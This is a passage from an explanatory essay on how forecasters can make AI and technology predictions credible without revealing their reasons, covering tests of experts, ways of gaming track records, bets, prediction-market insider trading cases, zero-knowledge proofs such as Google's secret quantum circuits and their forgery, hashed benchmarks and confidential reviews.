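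The argument assumes that the forecaster knows the test, that events don't react to the random numbers she draws, and that the tester regards no process as impossible. The last assumption is very generous to experts, and a test such as "an average Brier score below 0.2" doesn't satisfy it. If the events were really coin tosses, the best possible expert would say 50% every time, score 0.25 and fail. An audience can use such a test to keep out ignorant forecasters if it accepts that true experts will also fail on subjects that nobody can predict. The economist Colin Stewart proved more generally that effective testing is usually possible if the tester starts with some beliefs about how events arise and, given those beliefs, allows true experts a small chance of failing.

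Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future‐Independent Tests*, found another solution in tests that defeat every ignorant forecaster. These tests require a forecaster to say what she would predict in situations that have not arisen. The cooking-robot researcher might have to give one probability if the robot handles 15 kitchens this spring and another if it handles five. If she answered enough questions like these, she would be publishing much of her theory, which she wants to avoid.

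### Comparing two forecasters

Comparing two forecasters removes most of the difficulty. Al-Najjar and Weinstein showed in *Comparative testing of experts* (2008) that if one of two experts knows the true probabilities, a simple test can identify which one, to any desired precision and in a fixed time. According to *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019), tests of this kind use the likelihood ratio. The scorer divides the probability one expert gave to the actual outcome of each question by the probability the other gave it, then multiplies the ratios for all the questions together.

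Suppose the researcher says 80% on each of 20 questions, a rival says 50%, and 16 of the events happen. Each event that happens multiplies the ratio by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and each one that doesn't multiplies it by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The result is

1.6<sup>16</sup> × 0.4<sup>4</sup> ≈ 47,

so the outcomes were 47 times as likely under her forecasts as under the rival's.

The comparison works because an expert who knows more exposes another forecaster's ignorance. Suppose a coin toss decides whether household robots are about to succeed. A forecaster who doesn't know how the coin landed can announce the average of the probabilities for the two cases. If she is the only forecaster, no test can fault her, because the average correctly describes a world that begins with a coin toss. But if a second forecaster knows how the coin landed, his forecasts will soon fit the outcomes better than hers.

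Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, propose a test called cross-calibration, which checks whether each forecaster is calibrated on the occasions when the others gave a particular forecast. An example from Foster and Hart (2023) shows why this is stricter than ordinary calibration. Suppose it rains every second day. One forecaster says 100% and 0% on alternate days and is always right, while another says 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated. But it always rains on the days when the first says 100%, so the second forecaster's 50% is badly wrong on those days and she fails the cross-calibration test.

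A true expert passes Feinberg and Stewart's test whatever other forecasters do, and an ignorant one fails it except under a set of processes that is "small" in a topological sense, though such a set can still be likely. Feinberg and Stewart also show that when several ignorant forecasters take a similar test together, they cannot all be sure of passing, even if no true expert takes part. But if an ignorant forecaster can copy the expert before the scorer records the forecasts, no comparison can tell them apart.

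These theorems concern what a perfect strategist could do. A forecaster who wants to cheat in practice has easier options.

### Easier ways to build a good record

The simplest is to choose easy questions. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to each of 90 events that nobody expects, such as a robot winning Wimbledon next year, and 50% to ten questions that are truly uncertain. If none of the 90 happens, the average Brier score is

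(90 × 0.0001 + 10 × 0.25)/100 ≈ 0.025,

which looks superb and reflects no skill. Comparing the score with the crowd's exposes this, because the crowd would also have said 1%. It doesn't expose a forecaster who looks for questions that the crowd has neglected. If a laboratory publishes a new result in the morning and few people update their forecasts until the evening, anyone who forecasts at noon can gain a real lead using public news.

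She can also choose when to stop. A forecaster who is exactly as good as her rival has about a 2% chance of being two standard errors ahead after a fixed number of questions. If she checks ten times along the way and announces her record as soon as she is that far ahead, the chance rises to about 9%. Somebody else should choose the questions and the closing date to prevent both tricks. If she skips a question, the scorer can give her the crowd's forecast for it, so that skipping neither helps nor hurts.

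Even when every forecast is public, a forecaster with several accounts can cheat subtly by drawing attention only to the one that did best. If 100 accounts make slightly different forecasts with no more skill than their rivals, the best will typically finish about 2.5 standard errors ahead by luck. The remedy, as with seals, is a verified count of each person's accounts.

Contests reward exaggeration, as MacKay warned, and the gain can be large. Suppose 100 people compete on ten independent questions, and everybody correctly believes that each event has a 70% chance. If they all say so, they tie, and each has a 1% chance of the prize. Now one of them says 100% every time. Her expected Brier score is worse, 0.30 against 0.21, but she beats everyone else if at most one event fails to happen. The chance of that is

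0.7<sup>10</sup> + 10 × 0.3 × 0.7<sup>9</sup> ≈ 15%.

An audience should therefore give more weight to a forecaster's average score than to her having won something, particularly if the contest was short.

A forecaster can also predict events that she controls or knows about through her job. An employee who helps choose when her laboratory releases a model can forecast the month with 99% confidence and then make the forecast come true. Fortune (2026) describes a case outside AI. An editor of MrBeast's YouTube videos bet about $4,000 on questions about those videos on Kalshi, an American prediction market, with "near-perfect" success.

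A laboratory employee who is always right about release dates probably has good access, which may help her forecast what the next model can do. But her record is weak evidence for her forecasts of what models will do five years from now, and no evidence that her theories are sound. Scorers should report results separately for questions whose outcome the forecaster or her employer can decide.

### Spending a reputation on one false alarm

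The most troubling strategy uses an honest record. Suppose the researcher has answered 200 questions with an average Brier score of 0.10, which is very good. She then announces a 95% chance of some alarming capability within a year, though she doesn't believe it, because she wants a new law or a fall in a company's shares. The capability doesn't arrive, and she scores 0.95<sup>2</sup> = 0.9025 on that question. Her new average is

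(200 × 0.10 + 0.9025)/201 ≈ 0.104.

The logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes more heavily but hardly does better here, since the average only falls from −0.33 to −0.34. She still looks like an excellent forecaster on either scale and can do the same thing again.

The average hides how suspicious the failure is. Suppose that before the deadline her audience gave a 5% chance that the warning was insincere. Sincere 95% warnings fail 5% of the time, and suppose invented ones fail 70% of the time. After the failure, the chance that she was insincere is

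(0.05 × 0.7) / (0.05 × 0.7 + 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 42%.

People should therefore look at failed warnings one by one. By then, though, the law may have passed or the shares may have fallen.

The audience could agree in advance to give important warnings more weight. If this one counted as 50 questions, its failure would raise her average to 0.26. That would deter some cheats, but it would also deter honest forecasters, since one in 20 of their 95% warnings fails through no fault of theirs. Betting is related, since the forecaster chooses how much she will lose if she is wrong.

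### What a bet shows

Suppose the researcher stakes $1 to win $4 if the robot passes its test. If her probability is *p*, her expected gain is

4*p* − (1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 1,

which is positive only if *p* is above 20%. So if the money matters to her and she has no other reason to bet, accepting this bet shows that she believes at least 20%. It doesn't show whether she believes 25% or 90%. To support her announced 80%, she would have to accept much worse terms, such as staking $4 to win $1.

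Refusing a bet shows much less, because many people dislike risk or gambling, or have no money to spare. She may also be unable to find anyone to bet with. If people know she has a secret reason, those who think it may be good will refuse her terms. Most of those who accept will think she is bluffing, so the more credible her secret is, the harder it will be to find someone to bet against her.

The condition that the money matters rules out many of the people whose forecasts get attention. A $1,000 bet tells the audience nothing about what a billionaire believes. An interested bettor can even profit from losing. Suppose the founder of a robotics company privately believes 40% but publicly stakes $4,000 to win $1,000, as if he believed 80%. His expected loss is

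0.6 × $4,000 − 0.4 × $1,000 = $2,000.

If the publicity from a bet raises someone's chance of getting a $1 million investment by one percentage point, it is worth $10,000 to him. Other people bet as insurance. A programmer who fears losing her job to AI might bet on rapid progress at poor odds, so that she gets some money if she does lose it.

### Distant dates and catastrophes

Long bets tie up money. Suppose that in 2026 the researcher stakes $1 against a sceptic's $4 on a question that resolves in 2040, and either could otherwise earn 5% a year. After 14 years, the sceptic's $4 would have grown to about $7.92. The most he can collect from the bet is $5, so he should refuse it even if he is certain he would win. The two can avoid this problem by investing the stakes and giving the winner the proceeds, but they then need someone who will hold the money reliably for 14 years.

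An ordinary bet on human extinction can't work, because whoever predicted it would not be alive to collect. The usual solution is for the sceptic to pay first. In 2017 Bryan Caplan paid Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky promised to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by the start of 2030. If Yudkowsky had no use for the money in the meantime, accepting the bet would imply that he put the chance of extinction at 50% or more.

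But $100 now for $200 in 13 years is also a loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation, and anyone willing to borrow at that rate could make the same bet without expecting a catastrophe. If Yudkowsky could have earned 5% a year above inflation on the $100, the bet would have been worth taking at a probability of catastrophe of only about 6%. There is little doubt that Yudkowsky believes AI is dangerous, but the bet doesn't add much evidence of how strongly he believes it. A larger sum would add more, though Caplan would then have to worry about being repaid.

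Splitting a disaster forecast into steps helps here too, because people can bet on the early steps and collect their winnings normally.

### Manipulated prices

A prediction market combines many bets into a price. If a contract pays $1 when an event happens and trades at 30 cents, the price implies a roughly 30% chance. A company that wanted people to expect a breakthrough could buy contracts to raise the price.

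In 2006, Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter used a laboratory market to test whether traders who wanted a high price could distort it. Each trader held some information about what an asset was worth, and the experimenters paid some traders extra if the price was high. These traders did offer higher prices, but the market price was no less accurate than it was without them. Anyone who knew what the asset was worth could profit from the biased offers, and the other traders compensated by changing the prices at which they were willing to trade.

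A single trader may have distorted prices on a real betting market in 2012. During the last two weeks of the US presidential campaign, the trader accounted for about a third of the money bet on Mitt Romney on Intrade and lost close to $4 million. David Rothschild and Rajiv Sethi, who studied the trading records, found that Romney's price on Intrade stayed above his price on Betfair, a larger exchange. The trader may have wanted to make the campaign look closer than it was, but could also have firmly believed Romney would win or been insuring against his victory.

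The experiment had well-informed traders ready to correct the price, but many AI questions have few such traders. If hardly anyone is trading on whether a robot can cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, moving the price may take a few thousand dollars, not $4 million. And the person best able to correct a false price may be a forecaster who is trying to keep her reasons secret.

### Bets that give the secret away

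An honest bet can also reveal too much. If the contract costs 30 cents and the researcher believes the probability is 80%, she gains by buying until the price gets close to 80 cents, and everybody watching then sees roughly what she believes. She can hide her belief by betting less, but then the bet is weaker evidence of sincerity. The price doesn't reveal her training method, but it may encourage rival laboratories as much as a published forecast would.

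Bets have already leaked military secrets, according to Landymore's *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets* (2026). Polymarket is a large prediction market whose traders can use aliases. ABC News' *Soldier charged over Polymarket trades seeks dismissal* (2026) describes the prosecution of Gannon Van Dyke, an American special forces soldier, over bets on the removal of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Van Dyke took part in the raid that captured Maduro. Anyone who noticed a well-informed bet of that kind before a raid would have had a warning.

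AI companies have had similar leaks. In December 2025, a handful of Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by the 13th. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts made more than $13,000 between them, as The Information reported.

OpenAI dismissed an employee for using its confidential information on prediction markets, according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. The company did not name the employee or describe the trades. The same report cites Unusual Whales, a financial data company that searched Polymarket's public ledger and flagged 77 positions in 60 accounts as suspicious, all on OpenAI events since March 2023. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 new accounts with no trading history bet a total of $309,486 on the correct outcome.

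The browser bets look like a leak, but the Unusual Whales analysis can't prove it. It looked at features such as the age of an account and the size of its bet, which can be the same for an employee and an excited outsider. New accounts also open when a rumour spreads, and one insider may own several of them. Whether or not anyone broke a rule, a sudden $309,486 from new accounts gives a rival laboratory a useful hint about a launch date.

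### Rules against insider betting

Some people in the prediction-market industry have welcomed inside information because it makes prices more accurate. Polymarket and Kalshi have "actively courted" people who have it, according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*. Employers and prosecutors have become much stricter about its use.

In May 2026, US prosecutors charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer living in Switzerland, with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, alleges that he used an internal Google tool to see confidential data about the company's annual list of popular searches. Between mid-October and early December 2025, under the name AlphaRaccoon, he allegedly risked about $2.75 million on Polymarket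 questions about Google and made about $1.2 million. The data did not concern AI, but the same legal theory would cover an employee who bet on a model's test results. The law firm Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026) calls it the first case of its kind against an employee of a public company.

Spagnuolo asked the court to dismiss the charges in September. His lawyers do not flatly deny that he profited from inside information, according to another Wired report, quoted in Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026). They argue that the bets were ordinary gambling, not the financial contracts that the law covers. They also argue that the information had no commercial value to Google, and that US law does not reach a foreigner using a foreign platform. Polymarket is based in New York,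 but a company that presents itself as Panamanian formally runs its main market, which is closed to Americans.

Other rules have tightened too. Kalshi fined the MrBeast editor $20,000 and suspended him for two years, and his employer fired him. By August, Kalshi was trying to prove that it polices insiders, according to Hong's *Kalshi cracks down on insider trading* (2026). AppleInsider's *Apple officially restricts employee participation in prediction markets* (2026) reports that Apple restricted its employees' use of prediction markets in November.

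The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates these markets in the United States, approved new reporting requirements on 23 November (Crowdfund Insider, *CFTC Publishes Final Rule Concerning Data Reporting Requirements For Certain Event Contracts*, 2026). They apply to certain contracts whose traders put up the whole possible loss in advance. From 29 January 2027, exchanges must collect data identifying their traders (Tupikova, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*, 2026). This should make it harder for one person to trade under many names on American exchanges, but it may do little about Polymarket's offshore market. The data goes to exchanges and regulators, so the public will still not know whose trades moved a price.

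The rules prevent an AI company's employees from using bets as evidence when their secret reasons are strongest. An employee who has seen an unreleased model succeed or fail at a task can lose her job for betting on what she saw, and may face prosecution. The cooking-robot researcher is in a better position if the training method is her own idea and she has no duty to keep it confidential.

A forecaster could avoid moving a public price by betting privately with one person, who would learn her conclusion but not her method. They could name an arbiter and hand over the stakes in advance. But outsiders would still have to take the word of those involved that the bet was real and that she had not promised to return her opponent's money afterwards.

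## Zero-knowledge proofs that check a claim without showing the reasons

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a hidden argument passes a test while revealing nothing else about it. Sealed predictions, track records and bets can make people trust a forecaster more, but they don't test her argument. According to Bischoff's *Why mathematicians are hiding research results in zero-knowledge proofs*, cryptographers invented zero-knowledge proofs in the mid-1980s, and they work for any claim whose proof somebody could verify. That condition rules out most forecasts about AI, because nobody has a procedure for verifying a judgement about what machines will be able to do in 2028.

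### An example with two balls

Suppose Vera has a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical. She wants to convince a colour-blind friend that they differ, without telling him which is which. The friend holds both balls behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. Vera can see the colours, so she is always right. If the balls were the same colour, she would have to guess and would be right half the time. Her chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row would be 1/2<sup>20</sup>, or about one in a million.

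The friend ends up almost certain that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which is red. He heard only answers that he knew already, since he did the swapping, so he could have written the same list by himself. Cryptographers use this kind of argument to prove that an exchange reveals nothing beyond the truth of the claim. The same argument shows that a recording would not convince anyone else, because the two of them could have rehearsed it.

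A forecaster has to convince thousands of people who can't each question her in turn. The usual solution is to use a hash to generate the challenges she must answer, instead of having a person choose them. She fixes her secret material, hashes it, and derives the challenges from the result. She can't predict the challenges before she fixes the material, so she can't prepare for them, and anybody can check the finished proof later.

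### Public programs and private inputs

In a modern zero-knowledge proof, the prover runs a public program on a private input and publishes the output with a proof that the program produced it. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* gives the example of a program that adds two numbers. Someone who runs it on 2 and 3 can prove that the output was 5 without revealing whether the inputs were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

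The software that makes the proof simulates a simple processor and records its state after every step. Each state follows from the previous one by fixed rules, so the software can express the claim that the program ran correctly as a huge set of equations and prove that they all hold. Checking the proof is quick, but producing it takes far more computing than running the program.

To use this method, the cooking-robot researcher would need a program that can tell good reasons from bad ones. Such programs exist for arithmetic and for mathematical proofs in a formal language, but not for the claim that a training method which worked in four kitchens will work in 20 others. She could have the program use a language model to rate her argument, and prove that it scored nine out of ten. But she could also rewrite the argument until some version scored nine, and readers would not see what had produced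 that score.

The program also accepts whatever data she gives it. If she invents trial results, she can still prove that she averaged them correctly. A testing body could prevent this by digitally signing the real results, and the program could check the signature. Readers would then have to trust the testing body instead of the researcher.

### Google's secret quantum circuits

The closest this method has come to a real test is in quantum computing. Bitcoin and much of the internet's security rely on elliptic curves, whose points can be added together. A user's private key is a secret number, and the public key is a point computed from it. Ordinary computers can't feasibly work back from the point to the number, but a large enough quantum computer could, using an algorithm Peter Shor published in 1994.

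The size of the quantum computer needed for the attack depends on the circuit, which is the list of operations the machine carries out. The two numbers that matter most are how many logical qubits and how many Toffoli gates the circuit uses. Logical qubits are error-corrected units of quantum memory, each made from many physical qubits. Toffoli gates are resource-intensive basic operations, and their number largely determines how long the attack takes.

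At the end of March 2026, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues announced in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* that Google had much smaller circuits. One needed at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other at most 1,450 qubits and 70 million gates. The lowest previously published gate count was about 200 million, for a circuit with about twice as many qubits. The team estimated that its circuits would run on fewer than half a million physical qubits, nearly 20 times fewer than the previous estimate.

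The team kept the circuits secret so that they would not help an attacker. But it worried that an unsupported claim could itself do damage, since cryptocurrencies depend on public confidence. It therefore published a zero-knowledge proof for each circuit. The public program took the secret circuit as its input and did four things:

1. It computed the circuit's hash and published it, which committed the team to that circuit.
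2. It used the circuit's own contents to generate 9,024 random-looking test inputs.
3. It simulated the circuit on each input and checked the answer.
4. It checked that the circuit stayed within set limits: 1,175 qubits and 2.7 million Toffoli gates for the first, 1,425 and 2.1 million for the second.

In each test, the circuit had to add two points on the curve, the most computationally demanding part of Shor's algorithm. An ordinary computer can simulate this part because the circuits use only a restricted set of operations. The proof would have been impossible if checking the circuits had required a quantum computer.

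A circuit that gives wrong answers on 1% of inputs would pass all the tests with a probability of

0.99<sup>9,024</sup> ≈ 2<sup>−130</sup>,

so the proof is excellent evidence that each circuit is right at least 99% of the time. It is weaker evidence against smaller errors. Long, Pender and colleagues (2026), in *ECDSA.Fail*, describe a later contest to design similar circuits, with the same kind of test. The leading circuit in July passed on all 9,024 inputs but failed on 0.192% of 100,000 others. A circuit with that error rate should pass only about once in 34 million attempts. But entrants could make harmless changes to a circuit, each of which produced new test inputs, and have a computer search for a version that passed. This is a form of selective revealing, and it works whenever the prover can retry cheaply. Google claimed only 99% accuracy, and no feasible search would get a circuit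 with a 1% error rate through the test.

A hash alone would have shown much less. A reader of Scott Aaronson's blog post on the result, *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools*, asked how anyone could know that the published hash belonged to such a circuit. Craig Gidney, one of the Google researchers, replied that the proof ties the hash to a circuit that passed the tests. A sound proof therefore rules out an empty file behind one of Google's hashes, a possibility that Anthropic's hashes for undisclosed software flaws left open.

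### What the program did not check

The program tested one point addition, and a full attack needs 28 of them. Each also needs about 200,000 gates for looking up numbers in tables, so the first circuit's total is

28 × (2,700,000 + 3 × 2<sup>16</sup>) ≈ 81 million,

which is within the announced 90 million. Babbush and colleagues explain this calculation openly, using methods that other researchers had published, but the proof doesn't cover it.

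*Recommending Post-Quantum Native Design Under Epistemic Duress*, an analysis by the cryptography firm Symbolic Software, points out that the paper also doesn't explain how errors build up over the whole attack. If each addition has the 1% error rate that the proof allows, the simplest bound is that at most 28% of attacks could fail. An attacker could run the algorithm again, so this gap hardly changes the threat.

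The figure of half a million physical qubits assumes that about one operation in a thousand goes wrong. Small devices have achieved that error rate, but no machine of that size exists. The proof also does not cover when somebody will build one, which a bank deciding when to replace its encryption needs to know as well as how large a machine an attack would take. On timing, Gidney (2026), in *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, offers only a personal judgement that a machine able to break such encryption could exist within years, with a probability above 10% but not above 50%.

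Still, the proof influenced at least one decision. Symbolic Software called the result a strong signal but not conclusive evidence, and advised all its clients to design new systems to withstand quantum computers. It reasoned that wasting some engineering work by acting too early was better than permanently exposing secrets by acting too late. The firm was uneasy about the precedent, because people who have only a proof can confirm the claim its author chose to make but can't improve the circuit or find mistakes in it.

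### A forged proof of zero gates

In April, the security company Trail of Bits forged a proof that a circuit could add points correctly with 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates. Google's original checking software accepted the proof, although the circuit used about six million Toffoli gates. Google's program didn't check its private input carefully enough, so a specially prepared file could make it miscount gates and accept steps that no quantum computer can perform.

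Google fixed the bugs, and Babbush and colleagues issued a corrected version of the paper on 15 April, 16 days after the first. Trail of Bits said that the scientific claims were unaffected. But during those 16 days the proof had not established them, and anyone who believed the numbers was in effect relying on Google's reputation. A forger who claimed two million gates, rather than an absurd zero, would have been much harder to catch, because the forged proof was cryptographically indistinguishable from a genuine one.

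Trail of Bits concluded that zero-knowledge proofs move trust from scientific experts to programming languages, compilers, proof software and cryptographers. That can still be an improvement, because anyone may inspect the software, whereas only the team could inspect the circuits. Keegan Ryan found the bugs because Google had published its simulator with thorough instructions. But few readers can do the same, so most people who accept such a proof are trusting that somebody competent has looked for bugs.

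The proof system that Google used itself relies on elliptic curves, so a large quantum computer could forge proofs in it. A forecaster whose proof must still convince people in 2040 should either choose a system without this weakness or make sure others can confirm that the proof existed before such computers did.

### How long the secret lasted

On 1 June 2026, almost exactly two months after the announcement, Schrottenloher (2026), in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*, published a full design with similar costs. It needed about 1.5% more qubits than Google's circuits and between 6.5% and 10% fewer Toffoli gates. Schrottenloher, a researcher in Rennes, released the code too, so that others could reproduce the result. (Bischoff writes that the secret lasted only a few days, but Gidney's account, written on the day the design appeared, gives two months.)

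According to Gidney, Schrottenloher worked out the secret from the Google team's earlier papers. The most demanding step in adding points is a multiplication. Four months before the announcement, the team had published a way to multiply with less quantum memory, in a paper about a different algorithm. Gidney and his colleagues knew this when they released the proofs and didn't expect the secret to last the year.

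The contest that Long and colleagues describe began on 30 May. More than 100 people took part, most of them directing AI agents, and they ranked circuits by multiplying the number of qubits by the number of gates. By 26 July the best product was less than half of Google's. But the contest set an easier version of the task. When the organisers adapted the winning circuit for a full attack, it needed 1,162 qubits and 1.68 million gates per addition, a product about a third lower than Google's. *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (2026) cites an estimate, available by November, of 24.9 to 28.2 million gates for the whole attack, compared with up to 70 and 90 million for Google's two circuits.

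The AI agents did not rediscover the central idea by themselves. Entries that used it appeared only after Schrottenloher explained how to apply it to elliptic curves, even though the underlying technique was already in print. But Schrottenloher's paper came out only days after the contest opened, when few people had joined, so the agents had hardly had time to look. The episode is therefore only weak evidence that withholding a design can slow some people down.

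The reconstruction ended the secrecy, but it also gave readers better evidence for Google's claim than the proof had. They no longer had to trust the checking program, because they could study a circuit that needed about the same resources and see why it worked.

### Whether withholding the circuits was worthwhile

Babbush and Neven (2026), in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, give Google's reasons for withholding the circuit. Defenders need to know how few resources an attack now requires, or they will put off replacing their encryption. Google withheld the circuit itself because defenders don't need it and it would show bad actors how to attack. The company had discussed the matter with the US government, and it urged other research teams to follow its example. The full paper compares withholding the circuit to the embargo security researchers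 observe while a software maker fixes a flaw. Such embargoes usually last a few months, but researchers often extend them for flaws that are hard to fix, and replacing the encryption of a whole financial system is very hard.

A few months earlier, Scott Aaronson's *More on whether useful quantum computing is “imminent”* had considered a more drastic kind of secrecy. In March 1940, the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls estimated how much uranium-235 a bomb would need and told only the military. Aaronson expected that people who estimate the resources needed to break real encryption would eventually stop publishing too, and thought they might already have stopped.

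By April he had come to doubt that Google's secrecy would help much, since other groups now knew that a smaller circuit existed and might soon find it. The cryptographers he most respected also rejected the comparison with Frisch and Peierls, and told him that decades of experience favoured publishing. A reader of his blog pointed out that the two physicists had hidden the fact that a bomb was possible. If Werner Heisenberg, who worked on the German nuclear programme, had seen a zero-knowledge proof of even part of their conclusion, he would quickly have redone the calculation.

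Gidney later decided that publishing the proofs had been the wrong strategy. "We should just publish openly," he wrote. His first objection was that announcing a secret draws attention to it. Quantum computing is a tiny field, and he thought the publicity could multiply the number of people working on such a problem by a hundred. AI is a much larger field, so the increase would probably be smaller, but a proof about one neglected technique might still attract many people to it.

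He also argued that knowing a solution exists can be enough to find it. George Dantzig, as a student, solved two open problems in statistics because he thought they were homework. Any credible forecast has some of this effect, but a proof strengthens it by removing the suspicion of a bluff. Google's proofs also gave competitors exact numbers to aim for. A prover can reduce this problem by proving a looser limit, such as "under 2,000 qubits", though defenders would then underestimate the threat.

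Gidney's third objection was that publishing the proof could endanger whoever holds the secret. If quantum computers powerful enough to run the circuits already existed, criminals and hostile governments would learn from the proof whom to threaten. Publishing anonymously could avoid some of this danger, because the proof is equally valid whoever publishes it, unlike a track record, which belongs to a particular forecaster. But the author would have to give up the credit and hope that nobody could guess who was capable of the work.

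The outcome favours Gidney, but it is only one case. Google's earlier papers contained the main ideas, and a secret might last longer if fewer of its ideas had been published. But another reader of Aaronson's blog recalled that in 2017 somebody reconstructed a withheld attack on ordinary encryption within a week of its announcement. Two months of secrecy also did little good because no machine could run the circuits. The same delay could be more useful for a technique that draws dangerous abilities out of existing AI models, if developers used the time to install safeguards. However, outsiders would also find such a technique easier to rediscover, because many of them have models to experiment on.

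### What an AI forecaster could prove

Zero-knowledge proofs suit computed scores well. A program that computes an average Brier score from sealed forecasts would be far simpler than a simulator of quantum circuits, so reviewers would be more likely to find its bugs.

A laboratory might instead want to prove that an unreleased model scored 90% on a public benchmark. The private input would be the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The program would run the model on the questions and mark the answers. Bricman (2023) raised this possibility in *Hashmarks* but considered it speculative at the time.

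One obstacle is the amount of computation. Google's check took billions of processor steps, while a model with 100 billion parameters needs roughly 200 billion arithmetic operations for every word or part of a word it produces. Proving a long test this way would therefore require methods designed for neural networks. Another obstacle is that the "model" could be a list of the correct answers. To rule this out, the laboratory would have to publish a hash of the model before anyone released the questions.

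A zero-knowledge proof shows only what a laboratory has, not how the laboratory got it. Suppose a laboratory says that its model has proved a famous conjecture, but keeps the proof secret. It could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a public proof-checking program accepts the secret proof. Readers would then know that the laboratory had a correct proof of the conjecture, but not whether the model found it without help.

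Zero-knowledge proofs could also check claims about software flaws. The program could run a secret attack on a copy of the software and report whether it succeeded. Babbush and colleagues note that other researchers had already suggested this but had mostly demonstrated it on public flaws. If Anthropic could have simulated something as large as a web browser, such a proof would have given readers much better evidence on the day of publication than the company's hashes did.

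If a testing body had signed her trial results, the cooking-robot researcher could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that the robot's error rate fell by at least a fifth in each new kitchen, without revealing the number of trials or how she trained the robot. Her audience would still have to decide whether the improvement will continue in untested kitchens.

She might try to turn that last step into a calculation too, by writing a public forecasting program that takes her secret assumptions and prints a probability, then proving that it printed 80%. But she could have adjusted the assumptions until it did, so the proof would be hardly better evidence than her word.

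### Benchmarks with hashed answers

A hashed benchmark is similar to a zero-knowledge proof but simpler. It lets people test what an AI model knows about a dangerous subject without publishing the answers. In Bricman's protocol, experts write questions and send them to an auditor with the correct answers hashed. The auditor passes each question to the other experts, who send back their own answers, hashed in the same way. The auditor then drops any question that too few experts answered or for which the hashes don't match, and publishes the rest with the hashed answers. A developer can hash a model's answer and see whether it matches. The hashes don't reveal the answers to the auditor or to readers.

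Each answer must be unambiguous, because changing one letter changes the whole hash. The standard name of a chemical would work, but a paragraph explaining how to use it would not. The answer must also be hard to guess. A secret nonce can protect a short sealed prediction, but it can't be used here because everyone who takes the test must be able to compute the same hash. Bricman's solution is a deliberately slow hash function that takes about a minute per answer on one processor core, so trying 10,000 chemicals would take a week. This delay deters casual attackers more than rich ones, who could rent 1,000 cores and finish in ten minutes.

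Language models make it easier to guess the answers to a hashed benchmark. A model that is right only once in 100 attempts fails the test, but someone can hash all 100 attempts and see which one matches. The benchmark therefore becomes less secure as models improve, which is also when people most need it.

The questions remain public and can draw attention to dangerous subjects. Bricman cites evidence that al-Qaeda became interested in biological weapons only after its enemies had repeatedly said how easy such weapons were to make. One remedy is to hide the sensitive questions among harmless ones. But if only 10% of the questions matter, a model could get all of those wrong and still score 90%, and readers could not tell.

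A forecaster could use a hashed benchmark in her resolution criteria. She might predict that by June 2028 a publicly available model will answer 60 of 100 hashed questions about a dangerous laboratory technique. Everybody could see in advance what would count as success, and nobody would have to publish the technique. Because the model would be public, anyone could run the test and settle the forecast.

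With an unreleased model, outsiders would have to rely on the developer's report. A company that wanted to avoid regulation could say its model had failed, and one that wanted investors could claim a perfect score. The hashes would not reveal that either claim was false. Until developers can back such scores with zero-knowledge proofs, an independent party has to run the test.

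## Trusted intermediaries and how a confidential review is built

A human expert can judge whether success in four kitchens is a good reason to expect success in 20 others, which no zero-knowledge program could check. The cooking-robot researcher can get that judgement without publishing her training method by having a trusted intermediary review her reasoning in confidence. METR and the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, have reviewed AI companies' work in this way. The value of such a verdict depends partly on the rules the reviewers worked under.

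### The steps of a review

A review of her forecast could go as follows.

1. She publishes the forecast with its resolution criteria, seals her reasoning and trial records under a hash, and announces that a review will take place.
2. An organisation with no stake in the result chooses the reviewers.
3. The reviewers read the sealed files on a computer with no network connection, and can ask her for more.
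4. Each reviewer answers a list of questions that the organisation published before anyone opened the files.
5. On a date announced at the start, the reviewers publish their answers. She can ask them to cut dangerous details, but not to change an answer or hold it back.

Two recent pieces of AI regulation contain rules that such a review could borrow. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary tool that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The text of the code, in *AI Act Documents*, commits companies with the most advanced models to using outside evaluators in most cases. The evaluators must know the subject, have their own security procedures and agree to protect confidential information. They must not depend on the company for money, operations or management, and must reach their conclusions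 free from its control. The company picks the evaluators but must explain its choice to the regulator.

The code also limits how long a company can delay publication of outside testers' findings about a released model. The limit is 30 business days, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for example because publishing the findings would materially increase the risk. A forecaster with dangerous information could nearly always invoke that exception, and could use it to suppress an unfavorable verdict. A safer rule would let the forecaster remove sensitive details from the published review but not the reviewers' answers.

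Redactions can also hide a lot. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) lets AI developers redact parts of the safety documents they must publish. But they must describe the kind of material they removed and explain why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. If the researcher's reviewers followed the same rule, someone could later check whether the redactions were honest.

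### Four different verdicts

A company can truthfully announce that independent experts reviewed its reasoning even if they answered only an easy question. The experts may have found that the reasoning exists, that it is sound, that the stated probability follows from it, or that the company is right to withhold it.

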